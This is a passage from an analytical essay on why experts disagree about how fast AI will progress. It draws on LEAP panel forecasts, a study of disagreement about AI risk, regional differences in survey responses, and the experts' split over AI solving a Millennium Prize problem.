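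### How fast the world usually changes

One LEAP expert saw nothing in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release to justify expecting rapid progress over the next five. Another called progress over roughly the same period immense and thought five more years could bring highly autonomous systems. Both had seen the same products, so their disagreement seems to be about how much change a few years normally bring.

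The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could close gaps like this one. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The concerned participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

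Neither side moved far towards the other. The researchers expected one of the best questions they found to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. Yet when participants considered the next thousand years and a wider set of harms, including a large fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. The sceptics evidently thought AI could do great damage, but not that soon. The study concerned catastrophe rather than dates for human-level AI, and it had only 22 participants. But it is still the most direct evidence that exchanging information isn't enough to produce agreement, because the participants had read and answered one another's arguments.

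In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America. According to the 2017 report on the first round, the Asian group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, while the North American group gave it an even chance within 74. In 2023, respondents educated in Asia expected HLMI 11 years sooner than all other respondents combined. This is a different comparison, but it probably means that the gap had narrowed.

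These respondents had all published at the same leading venues and answered the same questions, so different definitions or access to research are unlikely to explain much of the difference in their forecasts. The survey grouped them by where they first studied, not where they worked, and some of the Asian group presumably had jobs in American laboratories. One guess is that people who grew up in an economy that doubled every seven or eight years find fast change more natural. Reading the questions in a second language could also matter, as could differences in age or specialty.

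### Capability and the pace of society

Forecasters can also agree about how AI will progress but disagree about how the world around it will change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They plot opinions on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and one for how seriously they take the obstacles to it. They place many AI company heads high on the first and low on the second, and themselves high on both.

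Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where an AI system might find drugs much faster but clinical trials would still take years. They also ask how regulators and researchers could make testing quicker. Someone who foresees such delays could accept Amodei's date for a capable system and still expect its main effects decades later. Ranking forecasters from "early" to "late" therefore mixes opinions about when a capable system will arrive with opinions about how soon its main effects will follow. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal", so the label doesn't imply small effects.

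They also disagree with the company heads about capability. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and its performance on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers produced by leading AI agents. Those rejections count against the view of a quarter of Anthropic's respondents, both staff and public, that AI could already do a study from start to finish.

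Anthropic's surveys suggest that the two groups disagree about unemployment mainly because they disagree about how much work AI will do. Sacher and colleagues found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was very similar in strength. Karger and colleagues had found that economists, by contrast, disagreed mostly about what capable AI would do to growth. These findings can both be right, because Sacher and colleagues compared the averages of two groups with very different experience of AI, while Karger and colleagues compared individuals within a single profession.

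The growth figures from Anthropic's surveys need more care because the company's economic model calculated them from each person's answers, and nobody in either group forecast them directly. Median growth in 2030 is 5.4% based on US adults' answers and 17.1% based on staff's. Park reports that beliefs about how much time AI saves contribute most to this difference. Even the public's figure is more than twice the 2.5% that economists expected for the late 2020s, so the model must be responsible for part of the result.

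### The spread within LEAP

Across the LEAP questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation in expert forecasts to uncertainty and 51% to disagreement. Disagreement accounts for a far larger share here than in the economists' growth forecasts. In the public's forecasts, uncertainty accounts for only 37% of the variation.

The median expert forecast that people will use generative AI in 18% of US work hours in 2030. The typical expert's 25th percentile was 9% and their 75th was 28%. Experts also disagreed with each other, with the middle half of their median forecasts running from 9% to 30%. Combining individual uncertainty with this disagreement gives a range of 7% to 35%. The typical expert's range alone leaves out about half of the variance.

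The chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 shows why the experts were so far apart. The median was 60%, but the top quarter gave at least 81% and the bottom quarter 30% or less. Their written reasons draw on nearly every explanation above:

- Many optimists cited Hassabis's remark in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems. Most pessimists either didn't mention it or dismissed it as company talk.
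- Optimists tended to count any meaningful help from AI, while pessimists read "substantially assist" more strictly. Some also pointed out that the prize rules require a wait of at least two years.
- Many pessimists started from the historical record of one solution in 25 years. Optimists mostly ignored that record or thought AI had made it irrelevant.

The remark was a useful clue about the problem, Navier–Stokes, though OpenAI rather than DeepMind released the solution. Half of the group gave a probability of either 30% or less or at least 81%. The median of 60% shows none of this and, on its own, suggests that the group thought success slightly more likely than not.

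### What wide disagreement means

The experts' answers are a strong argument against relying on any one of them. Whatever the right probability was in 2025, at least a quarter of the experts were more than 25 percentage points away from it. Professional background also made hardly any difference to the answers, which is odd if they reflect professional knowledge. The forecasts still seem to carry some information, since even the cautious experts expected a great deal of progress. Three-quarters of all the experts expected AI's best score on the FrontierMath benchmark to rise from 19% at the time to at least 60% by the end of 2030.

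Others think the panel's most useful finding is the spread of its forecasts, which shows that informed people can't rule out either fast or slow progress. A government that looked only at the median date of 2050 might postpone a programme that takes ten years to set up, although the experts' figures imply about a one in five chance of AGI by 2039. This reading makes the best use of LEAP's data, but even a wide range of opinions can be too narrow, because the whole panel may share a mistake.

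The strongest case for giving one group more weight is for people at the leading companies. They see new models first, and their expectations for mathematics look much better after the autumn of 2026 than the typical forecaster's. AI specialists also beat superforecasters on the 2022 tournament's AI questions. But company heads have missed dates too, and picking a group just after its greatest success rewards luck as well as insight. Among LEAP's own groups, changing the weights would barely matter because their medians are so close.

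Weighting individuals by their accuracy could matter more, since most of the disagreement is between people in the same group, but an early attempt was discouraging. Murphy and colleagues split 832 members of the public into a more accurate and a less accurate half, based on their results on 24 earlier short-run questions. The two halves were indistinguishable on about half of the 68 forecasts about AI progress. The more accurate half expected less progress on 28% of the forecasts and more on 22%.
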